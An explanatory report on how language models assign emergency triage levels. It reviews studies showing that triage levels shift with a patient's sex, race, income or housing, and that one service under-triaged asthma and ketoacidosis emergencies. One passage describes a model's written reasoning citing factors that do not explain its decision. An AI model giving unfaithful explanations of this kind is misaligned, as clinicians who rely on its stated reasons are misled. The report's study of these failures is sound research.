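# Language models as decision-makers: bias, explanation and trust in triage and other high-stakes choices

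## How does a language model come to make a decision about a person?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers a written request, called a prompt, with more text. People first used these systems mostly to draft and summarise, but now also ask them for judgements about individual people, such as how soon a patient needs a doctor, which applicant should get an interview, or whether a borrower will repay. Triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, is a useful case to study because a wrong answer can do harm within hours and hospitals already have a standard scale for marking the answer.

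### From text to decision

The basic design of a language model is meant for predicting text, not for making decisions. During training, developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The trained model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A later stage, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and human norms, so that it tends to respond to a question with an answer.

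To get a triage decision from a language model, a developer puts the case notes into the prompt with an instruction, such as "reply with one urgency level from 1 to 5". Suppose the model then gives "2" a probability of 65% and "3" a probability of 35%. If the software always picks the most likely option, a method called greedy decoding, the answer is level 2 on essentially every run. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same patient gets level 2 on about two runs in three and level 3 on the others. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tried both methods on six models, using greedy decoding for their main results and a majority vote over five random draws as an alternative. In the invented example above, a vote of five would return level 2 about 76% of the time, so voting reduces the variation but doesn't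 remove it.

A model's output can also be a ranking or a probability instead of a category. A recruiter may ask for a ranking of 200 applicants, while a clinic may ask for a probability and then need a rule for acting on it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps, using one prompt to get the probability that a patient needs emergency care and another to get a recommendation. Going from the probability to a recommendation requires a value judgement, which the paper expresses as a cost ratio: the number of unnecessary referrals considered as bad as one missed emergency. If *p* is the probability of an emergency and *R* is the cost ratio, keeping the patient away from the emergency department has an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and referring the patient has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is therefore the better choice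 whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + *R*), which is 50% at a ratio of 1 and about 9% at a ratio of 10. Two clinics with different ratios could accept the same estimate of 20% for the same patient and make opposite decisions, each consistent with its own ratio. A model that receives no cost ratio still has to choose a recommendation, and its choices then imply a ratio that nobody set.

How much this matters to the patient depends on the model's role. In an informing role, the model summarises a record or a guideline and a person forms the judgement. In a recommending role, it proposes a decision, such as a triage level, and a person accepts or overrides it. A model decides alone when its output takes effect without anyone checking it. The boundaries between these roles are not always firm. If a recruiter asks for the best ten of 200 applicants and reads only those ten, the model has made a recommendation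 about ten people and decided alone about the other 190. Someone at home who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital also receives a recommendation, but the person acting on it is the one least able to check it, and no clinician reviews it.

### Triage and the Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Severity Index is a five-level scale from 1, for patients who need resuscitation, to 5, for those who are not urgent. Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it. It puts patients in order but, unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales, sets no maximum waiting time for each level.

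A nurse works through four decision points, A to D, as in this invented case. Ellen Marsh, 58, walks in one evening with pressure across her chest that began two hours ago. She feels sick and unusually tired. Her heart rate is 96 beats a minute, she takes 18 breaths a minute, and her blood oxygen is 97%.

At decision point A, the nurse checks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing. Marsh does not, so she is not level 1. At point B, the nurse checks whether the patient is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. A nurse who suspects that active chest pain comes from a blocked heart artery assigns level 2 at this point and stops.

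If the nurse instead puts the symptoms down to indigestion, the next step is point C, where the nurse estimates how many types of resource the patient will probably need. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. A blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one resource because they are the same type. Marsh needs two types, blood tests and an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), so she is placed at level 3. At point D, the nurse checks vital signs as a safety measure, and should reconsider the level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has blood oxygen below 92%. None of Marsh's readings is outside these limits, so she stays at level 3, behind every level 2 patient in the room.

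Her place in the queue therefore depends on one judgement at point B. The Association cites research that found nurses' accuracy at this point to be about 43%. It also warns that heart patients may arrive with fatigue, nausea or weakness instead of the classic chest pain, so it tells nurses to pay close attention to women. If Marsh is having a heart attack, level 3 is under-triage, a rating less urgent than the case warrants. Over-triage, the opposite error, takes a bed and staff time from somebody else.

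### Bias, explanation and reliance

In the descriptive sense, bias is a systematic shift in decisions caused by some feature of the input, with no blame implied. A model that rated 85-year-olds with stomach pain as more urgent than 25-year-olds with the same pain would have an age bias, and many doctors would approve, since such pain is more often dangerous in older people. Bias in the moral sense is a shift that is also unfair. Unfairness can't be established by measurement alone, because someone has to argue that the feature should not count.

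Researchers commonly look for a shift with a counterfactual test, giving the model two versions of a case that differ in one feature and comparing the decisions. For Ellen Marsh, they would change the name to Alan and "woman" to "man" and keep every symptom and reading the same. If Alan gets level 2 and Ellen level 3, the decision has flipped, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which this happens. With random draws and the 65–35 split described earlier, two identical copies of the notes would receive different levels about 46% of the time, so a flip rate means little until the researcher knows how often decisions change between identical copies. Some flips are also correct. For example, lower abdominal pain in a woman of 30 may come from an ectopic pregnancy, which the Association places at level 2 even in a stable patient.

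An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. Language models readily supply one as written reasoning, the step-by-step text a model produces before or with its answer. A faithful explanation names what actually drove the decision. Suppose the written reasoning for Ellen's level 3 cites her stable vital signs. Alan had the same vital signs and got level 2, so vital signs cannot explain why their levels differ. The reasoning leaves out the feature that does explain it, though a nurse might well accept the reasoning because it sounds sensible.

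Trust is a person's attitude to a system, and reliance is whether the person follows its advice. A nurse who thinks poorly of a triage tool may still accept the levels it assigns because disputing them takes time. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. A nurse who overrides a correct level 2 for Marsh has relied too little on the tool, even if scepticism about it is generally healthy.

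### Who already uses these models

Many patients use AI for health advice. In a US poll from early 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of adults had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. It also found that 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, which is effectively triage. KFF (2026) reported in June that 29% now use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. West Health (2026), working with the pollster Gallup, found a slightly lower figure of one adult in four in a survey from late 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has an interest in reporting high usage, says in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health care each day.

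People turn to AI for health advice mostly for practical reasons. Of the people in KFF's March poll who had used AI for health, 65% said a major reason was wanting quick advice, 19% the cost of seeing a provider, and 18% not having a regular provider or an appointment. That last figure was 38% among users under 30. About four in ten people who asked about their physical health did not follow up with a professional. Some of them had presumably been rightly reassured, but for the rest the AI's recommendation was in effect the final decision.

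Doctors also use the technology, though mainly in the informing role. The American Medical Association found that 81% of physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023 (*AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*). In *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, O'Reilly (2026) reports that 39% of physicians used it to summarise research and standards of care, 28% for paperwork (billing codes, charts or visit notes), and only 17% for help with diagnosis.

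### How well models reason about medical cases

The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April. They ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, which newer models have since replaced. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources.

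In the experiment closest to triage, Brodeur and colleagues used the written records of 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. They gave each record, as it stood at three moments, to the model and to two attending physicians. Two other physicians graded the resulting lists of diagnoses without being told whether the model or a physician had written them. One grader could not tell the source in 84% of cases, and the other could not in 94%.

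| Share of cases with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| At admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, where the record contains the least information. The notes came unedited from hospital files, which answers the common complaint that models succeed only on tidy textbook cases. But the result is about diagnosis. The team point out that emergency decisions often centre on triage, where the patient goes next and immediate treatment, and that their model had only text, without the patient's colour or voice. In a less quoted finding, from a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview named a median of 92% of the diagnoses a doctor cannot afford to miss, which was not significantly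 better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. For Ellen Marsh, those diagnoses matter more than the single best guess. Gustavo Carneiro, a machine-learning professor who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, called the paper excellent but objected to the press release, which described the model as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions".

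Srirag and colleagues tested language models on the triage decision itself, scoring their agreement with the correct Emergency Severity Index level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and larger misses lower the score more. Given the complete record, six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. A triage nurse, though, starts with a conversation and has no complete record. The team therefore also used 50 simulated conversations that arrived a few turns at a time, and the models could wait for more turns before answering. The best model scored 0.30, while three expert clinicians scored 0.89 or higher. In the four models whose internal probabilities the team could read, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of between two and six. Software wrote those 50 conversations because privacy rules protect real ones, but further turns did not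 improve the models' performance on conversations that clinicians wrote.

A model's decision also depends on who supplies the facts. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues in which a model gave accurate triage advice when it received the scenario directly. It was far less accurate when members of the public typed in the details, partly because they left things out. The same commentary covers a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, under-triaged over half of the emergencies.

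### Why hospitals might want help

Human triage leaves room for improvement. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the triage levels nurses assigned with the treatment and tests patients went on to need, across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. By that measure, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, rating 28.9% too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. Using the scale, they identified about two-thirds of critically ill patients. This is a hard standard because nurses can't know at triage what later tests will show, but that doesn't explain why the rate of under-triage varied threefold between hospitals.

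The harm from a triage error depends on what the hospital does next. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) reports that nurses under-triaged about 37% of 5,929 patients with one of three life-threatening conditions. Among patients with a tear in the aorta, those who were under-triaged waited about 9 minutes longer for a scan order and spent 64 minutes longer in the department. For one major type of heart attack, under-triage caused no meaningful delay, probably because nurses in these hospitals order an electrocardiogram within minutes for any suspected case. A rule like that would protect Marsh even at level 3, if someone first suspected a heart problem.

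Triage errors also affect some groups of patients more than others. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which Black patients at Veterans Administration hospitals received less urgent triage levels than white patients, along with studies of under-triage in older people and of inaccurate decisions about women with chest pain. It also cites evidence that experienced nurses tend to under-triage and newer ones to over-triage, so experience does not reliably prevent errors. Colleagues sometimes press a nurse to assign a patient a less urgent level because the department is full, a practice the Association calls dangerous. A model that works from the notes alone has no information about how crowded the department is, and it can apply the same instruction to every patient at any hour. But it learned medicine from text that people wrote, and it may have learned their habits of judgement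 too.

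## Do patients with the same symptoms get the same triage decision?

Language models don't always give patients with the same symptoms the same triage decision. In one large test from 2026, changing a patient's sex and first name changed the triage level in 10% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. These figures overstate the bias, because some models change their answers almost as often when nothing relevant in the notes has changed. After accounting for this, the remaining shift is smaller and varies by model, and it doesn't always disadvantage the group people would expect.

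### How to read a flip rate

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 pairs of notes, identical except that one patient in each pair is a woman and the other a man. In 120 pairs the two patients get different triage levels, so the flip rate is 12%. The woman gets the less urgent level in 60 of those pairs and the man in the other 60. The model is sensitive to the patient's sex but favours neither women nor men. If the woman had got the less urgent level in 80 of the 120 pairs and the man in 40, the flip rate would still be 12%, but the model would disadvantage women, who would get the less urgent level in 40 more pairs than men.

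Some decisions would change even between identical copies of the notes. If 40 of 1,000 repeat runs produce a different decision, this error floor is 4%. Subtracting it from the 12% leaves 8 percentage points attributable to the patient's sex.

This subtraction works well when repeat runs rarely disagree, but it can hide a bias when many cases are borderline. Suppose a model that samples its answers gives Alan Marsh level 2 on 65% of runs and level 3 on the rest, while Ellen, with the same symptoms, gets level 2 on only 55%. Their levels will differ in 48.5% of pairs, only slightly more than the 46% for two identical copies of Alan's notes. But Ellen will get the less urgent level in 29% of pairs, and Alan in only 19%. The flip rate barely rises because the bias mostly changes the direction of flips that would have happened anyway.

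### Women and men

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran this kind of test on five models. They drew 9,368 cases from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index and eight types of complaint. Each case gave the patient's real age, sex, complaint, vital signs and medications. The records contain no names, so the researchers added first names typical of the patient's sex and race. They then made a second version of each case by changing the sex and choosing a new name typical of the same racial group. They excluded 22 cases from the comparison, such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, where changing the sex made no medical sense. The models made 374,275 decisions across four wordings of the instruction, and the results here are for the plain wording.

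| Model | Flip rate | Flips against the woman for each flip against the man | Net pairs per 1,000 in which the woman fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 44 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −18 |

The last column follows from the two before it, and a minus sign means that men fare worse. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the imbalance could be due to chance. Young and Matthews call the ratio in the third column a female-to-male under-triage ratio. DeepSeek's ratio of about 2 means that, among the 12% of pairs in which the levels differed, the woman got the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. It does not mean that DeepSeek under-triaged women twice as often as men overall. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the net effect. Nemotron's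 0.92 is much closer to 1 than Gemini's 1.34, but Nemotron changed its answer so often that its net effect against men is about as large as Gemini's against women.

Some of each flip rate may be noise, because a model can give different levels when it reads the same notes twice. Young and Matthews measured this noise only for Gemini, which gave a different level in 2 of 499 repeat runs (0.4%). Two other results suggest that the noise is far higher for some of the other models. As an attempted remedy, the researchers removed the name, age and sex from the notes, which should have made the two versions of each case identical. DeepSeek still gave different levels in 11.9% of pairs, Mistral in 13.5% and Nemotron in 63.5%. In a separate run, they replaced each patient's name with another of the same sex and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha, and 9.9% of DeepSeek's decisions changed.

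For these three models, the flip rate probably reflects mostly instability, so the range from 9.9% to 43.8% is weak evidence of which model is most biased. DeepSeek may still be biased, because its flips split evenly when the notes gave no name, age or sex, but went against women by more than two to one when those details were present. This is the borderline pattern from the Marsh example, where the flips change direction while their total number hardly changes.

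The bias against women was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek's chest pain flips went against the woman 91 times and against the man 10 times, and Gemini's ratio of flips against women to flips against men was nearly five to one. The ratio also varied with age. Gemini's overall ratio rose from 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those 65 and over, while DeepSeek's peaked at 2.90 between 45 and 64. Young and Matthews point out that human care shows a different pattern, in which the gap between women's and men's death rates from heart attacks is widest among younger patients. The models therefore did not simply copy the human pattern, even if they learned their bias from medical writing.

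The two models that tilted against women also seem to do so for different reasons. DeepSeek's decisions tilted by 1.57 to 1 when the patient's sex changed but the name stayed the same. Gemini's flips were evenly split in that test and tilted only when the name changed as well.

### Are nurses any fairer?

A hospital choosing between a model and its current practice needs to know how biased nurses' own decisions are. Nobody can show a nurse the same real patient twice, once as a woman and once as a man. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, therefore trained a language model to imitate nurses and tested the model instead.

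Researchers used records of 144,888 visits to the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital between 2016 and 2021. They trained a language model on half of the visits to predict the level that the triage nurse had assigned. On the other half, its agreement with the nurses was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. They then used a second language model to reverse the patient's sex in each record in that half, and compared the levels that the first model predicted for the two versions. The predicted levels differed for 8.4% of patients.

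The paper's headline result is that the female version was 2.1 percentage points more likely to get a less urgent level. This figure is the sum of two measurements of the same gap, 1.3 points for men rewritten as women and 0.8 points for women rewritten as men. It makes more sense to average them, which gives about 1.1 points, or 11 pairs in 1,000. That fits the paper's own estimate that women's levels were on average 0.011 of a level less urgent. The same correction would halve the paper's estimate that women in France are given a less urgent rating because of their sex more than 200,000 times a year.

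Averaging the two directions also cancels out any error from the rewriting that is the same in both. When the team left out the recorded sex and changed only the wording of the notes, the ratings shifted in the same direction by 10 to 12 points, whether the patient started as a man or a woman. Gender can't explain that, so the rewriting had probably changed something else in the notes.

The team repeated the exercise with records from the Boston hospital that Young and Matthews later used. By the same arithmetic, the gap for the imitated Boston nurses was about 22 pairs in 1,000, between Gemini's 17 and DeepSeek's 44. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected patients differently and gave the models different notes. Still, it suggests a hospital could narrow its gender gap or double it, depending on which model it bought.

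Some of the bias measured in the imitation might come from the text the language model was trained on before it was trained on triage, rather than from the nurses. To check, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a smaller model on Bordeaux notes alone. It showed almost as much bias on one measure and less on another, which suggests that most of the bias came from the hospital's data.

A harder objection is that nurses see and hear things they don't write down. Suppose that, among patients with the same written notes, the men tend to look more ill. A nurse who rates them as more urgent would be right, and a model trained to imitate nurses would learn to use sex as a substitute for the missing information. Guerra-Adames and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the model may exaggerate the patterns it learned. An earlier paper from the same team, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency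 Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), offers some evidence against this explanation. The gap between men's and women's ratings was smaller for more experienced nurses. Experienced and new nurses presumably see similar patients, so if the men really did look more ill, the gap should not shrink with experience. It was also larger when the nurse was a woman and when the patient reported more pain.

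### Race, income and housing

Much of the evidence on other characteristics comes from one group at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, or from tests built on their method. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the main study in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient descriptions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half the cases were real and half were synthetic, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. Thirty-one of the descriptions gave the patient a social identity, and the control gave none.

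Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the control, and more often than physicians did for the same cases. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the clinical facts warranted. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, while often recommending basic tests or none for those on low and middle incomes.

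The models gave poorer patients fewer scans, but they also sent several marginalised groups for more urgent and more invasive care than those patients needed. Extra care can harm patients, because invasive procedures carry risks and a mental health referral can distract from a physical illness.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested sex and race together because a model could treat Black women differently without showing a difference for women or Black patients overall. They wrote 12 versions of each of 205 Boston patients' cases, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After dropping patients with too little data, they tested seven models, all now several generations old, on the remaining 2,280 versions. Race had a significant effect in five of the models and sex in three.

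In all three of those models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet), women received the more urgent ratings, the opposite of DeepSeek's pattern. The widest gap between groups was two-thirds of a level, in GPT-4o-mini, where Native Hawaiian women averaged 2.38 and white men 3.05. Lee and colleagues write that white men came last in every model, but their own averages show this in only three, including one tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of either characteristic. It is unclear why some models would favour groups that usually get worse care. Lee and colleagues suggest that post-training intended to make models safe may have overcorrected, but they did not test this.

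Other results are more reassuring about triage itself. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a preprint from May 2026, applies the Mount Sinai method to OpenEvidence, a service that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily. Across 100 cases and 20 patient descriptions, its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent, but its advice on mental health screening varied. It recommended screening in 78% to 87% of responses about homeless patients and 47% of those about Black transgender women, compared with 9% when the notes gave no identity.

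*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) also found the clearest differences in mental health referrals, though the effects were much smaller. It covered 136,000 responses from ten models about patients with digestive complaints. The odds of a referral were about 1.6 times as high for a Black homeless patient, and about 1.5 times as high for a patient on a low income, as for a patient with no stated identity.

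*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect of race or gender on triage, but with only 60 vignettes and 960 responses, it could have missed a gap as small as the one in Bordeaux. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt 25 times on three Chinese models, which makes it easier to separate a real shift from noise. Changing the patient's sex, ethnicity, income, education or insurance significantly altered where the correct diagnosis ranked in 11 of 19 cases, but didn't consistently favour or disadvantage any particular group. However, the models referred ethnic minority, low-income and uninsured patients to other hospitals more often.

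These results are weak evidence that language models consistently give any racial group less urgent triage levels. The evidence that a patient's social identity affects mental health recommendations is much stronger, because the effect appeared across different models and medical specialities, though the studies share a method and some authors. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the Mount Sinai test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement over GPT-4o, and apparently worse results on several measures. More capable models have since replaced GPT-5, so a hospital would need new results for whichever model it plans to use.

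### Three standards of fairness

Whether a model is fair also depends on the standard used to judge it. Equal group rates require the model to give urgent levels to the same share of women as of men. Counterfactual fairness requires a patient's level to stay the same when only their identity changes. Equal calibration requires a given level to carry the same risk in each group, so that women and men at level 3 need hospital admission equally often.

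All five models that Young and Matthews tested met the standards for group rates and calibration but failed the one for flips. The share of patients at level 1 or 2 differed between the sexes by at most 2.4 percentage points, within the 5-point limit the researchers had set in advance. Admission rates at each level differed by at most 2.6 points, against a limit of 3. But every model changed its decision in more than 5% of pairs, the limit for flips. A hospital that checked only group rates and calibration would have approved DeepSeek, which tied for the smallest calibration gap, at 1.3 points, but had the strongest tilt against women.

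Some standards can't all be met at once, however good the model is. Suppose a model raises an alarm for each patient it classes as an emergency, and two groups of 1,000 patients contain different numbers of emergencies. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the emergencies (its sensitivity), and 80% of its alarms are correct (its precision).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True emergencies | 500 | 200 |
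| Emergencies the model catches | 400 | 160 |
| Total alarms | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Patients without an emergency | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

An alarm is equally likely to indicate a real emergency in both groups, as calibration requires. But non-emergency patients in group A are four times as likely to set off an alarm as those in group B. The overall alarm rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

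The arithmetic behind this is general. If *p* is the share of true emergencies in a group, *s* is the sensitivity and *v* is the precision, then

false-alarm rate = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

When two groups have the same *s* and *v*, only *p* can differ, so the group with more emergencies must have the higher false-alarm rate, except in trivial cases such as a model that never raises a false alarm. The developer could raise group B's false-alarm rate to 20% by allowing 160 false alarms instead of 40, but then only half of group B's alarms would be correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved, as Young and Matthews recount, that such standards are incompatible when groups differ in their underlying rates, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

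Making the same decision regardless of a patient's sex can also conflict with calibration, although Chouldechova's proof doesn't cover this case. Suppose that, among patients with identical notes, 12% of the women and 4% of the men have a dangerous condition. A model that ignores sex will give them all the same triage level, even though the women are three times as likely to have the condition. For the level to indicate the same risk for both sexes, the model would have to take sex into account.

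### When should identity count?

Researchers have dealt with medically relevant differences between patients in several ways. Young and Matthews removed cases tied to one sex, such as pregnancy, as did Guerra-Adames and colleagues. Lee and colleagues assumed that identity should never change the triage level, though they acknowledged that sex sometimes justifies a different decision. The Mount Sinai team compared the models with physicians, whose decisions give some idea of what the clinical facts support but may also be biased.

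A difference in risk calls for a different decision only when the two risks fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. So even if a man of 58 with chest pain is more likely to be having a heart attack than a woman of 58 with the same symptoms, that alone doesn't justify DeepSeek's tilt. Suppose the risk is 15% for Ellen Marsh and 25% for Alan. If the hospital counts a missed heart attack as 10 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent response, the threshold is about 9%, and both patients need urgent care. If it lowered that ratio to four, the threshold would rise to 20% and only Alan would be treated as urgent, but few doctors would accept that ratio for a possible heart attack. Both patients would also be level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index, which rates suspected cardiac chest pain the same for either sex.

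Some extra mental health screening is reasonable for homeless patients, because mental illness is more common among them. A rise from 9% to around 80% across a mixed set of emergency cases is much harder to justify, because the word "homeless" then largely determines whether patients are screened, whatever brought them in. It is also hard to think of a medical reason why a high income should make a patient more likely to get an MRI scan.

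### What vignettes leave out

A triage nurse notices how a patient looks, breathes and walks, and may hear from relatives or an ambulance crew. Vignettes include almost none of this, and Young and Matthews acknowledge that they tested the assignment of levels from text, which is not the same as triage. Their results are not necessarily a lower bound on the bias in real encounters, although they describe them as one. A patient's voice and appearance could give a model more opportunities for bias, but they could also supply enough clinical evidence to outweigh the patient's sex.

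Counterfactual tests can miss some bias because they keep the symptoms word for word the same. For example, a model might underestimate the urgency of the fatigue or nausea that some women report during a heart attack. Giving Alan the same symptoms as Ellen would not reveal this, since both would get the same wrong triage level. The model would pass the test but still miss more heart attacks in women than in men.

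The tests may also exaggerate the effect of identity. A model is likely to treat identity as relevant when a vignette introduces someone as a homeless Black transgender woman just before listing the symptoms. In a real record, the same information may be scattered over several pages or missing.

The percentages also can't be applied directly to a hospital, because Young and Matthews deliberately included more patients from the rarer triage levels. Level 1 patients made up 16.8% of their cases, compared with 5.9% of the visits they drew from. None of the models decided how long a real patient waited, so the tests couldn't measure how many patients would have come to harm. That would depend partly on what each hospital does after triage, as it did for the Californian heart attack patients described earlier.

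## Why do models miss emergencies?

Language models usually rate an emergency as more urgent than other cases, yet some still advise the patient to wait. Much of the debate about the cause concerns one test, in which ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, instead of going to hospital, in 52% of clear emergencies. Critics blame the test's multiple-choice format. Other researchers point to an unstated judgement about how bad it is to miss an emergency, or to a failure to use evidence that comes after the patient's main complaint. Each explanation probably accounts for some of the misses. The 52% figure comes from only two medical conditions, so it is a poor guide to emergencies in general.

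### What ChatGPT Health got wrong

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it in January 2026, and published their results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the scenario included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". They tested each of the 60 versions with 16 combinations of these details and collected 960 answers.

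The possible answers to each prompt were A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians decided which answer was correct and accepted two neighbouring answers in borderline cases.

Only four of the 60 vignettes were clear emergencies, and they covered two patients. One was a 36-year-old whose asthma attack had continued after four uses of a rescue inhaler. The other was a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. After a reviewer questioned the small number, the team added four textbook emergencies.

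| Emergency | Information in the vignette | Answers that under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms, history and test findings | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms, history and test findings | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic tear | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

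The 52% rate comes from the 64 answers about asthma and ketoacidosis, 33 of which missed the emergency. All 33 chose C. Including the textbook emergencies lowers the rate to 17%. Neither figure is the rate among real patients, which depends on the emergencies they have. The reviewer, whose comments the journal published alongside Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, also noted that varying the details rarely changed the answer. The 960 answers therefore amount to far fewer independent tests.

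ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs in its explanations. In the asthma case, it noted a raised carbon dioxide level, which can mean that breathing is starting to fail, but discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". In the ketoacidosis case, the test findings confirmed the diagnosis but made the triage worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues list the explanations for those five misses in their supplement, and some describe normal potassium or kidney readings as reassuring.

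In mild cases, ChatGPT Health instead erred by recommending too much care. It told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, usually within weeks, but sent none of them to the emergency department. When the physicians accepted either C or D, it chose C 73% of the time.

The remarks from friends and family cannot explain the missed emergencies, because they had no significant effect in clear cases. In borderline cases, 13.3% of answers differed from the usual answer for that vignette when a remark was included, compared with 3.3% without one. The published odds ratio of 11.7 compares answers within the same scenario and has a wide margin of error, from 3.7 to 36.6. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. Some remarks were false alarms instead of reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 changed answers were less urgent than usual.

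### Did the multiple-choice format cause the misses?

The prompt also told the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these restrictions caused the triage failures. Their first experiment, published in March, used 17 scenarios of their own. Five models averaged 64% accuracy with the restrictions and 70% without them.

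Answer format had the largest effect in the asthma scenario. When GPT-5.2 had to pick a letter, it chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs, but when it answered in its own words, it recommended the emergency department in all 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models gave the right advice every time in both formats.

The team then ran Ramaswamy's 60 original vignettes on six models, and the advantage of free text disappeared.

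| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct across 60 vignettes | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since dropped their general claim that natural conversation fixes models' triage errors. They now argue that the format can raise or lower the measured failure rate. On the rewritten emergencies, for instance, asking for a letter instead of free text cut under-triage from 50% to 21%.

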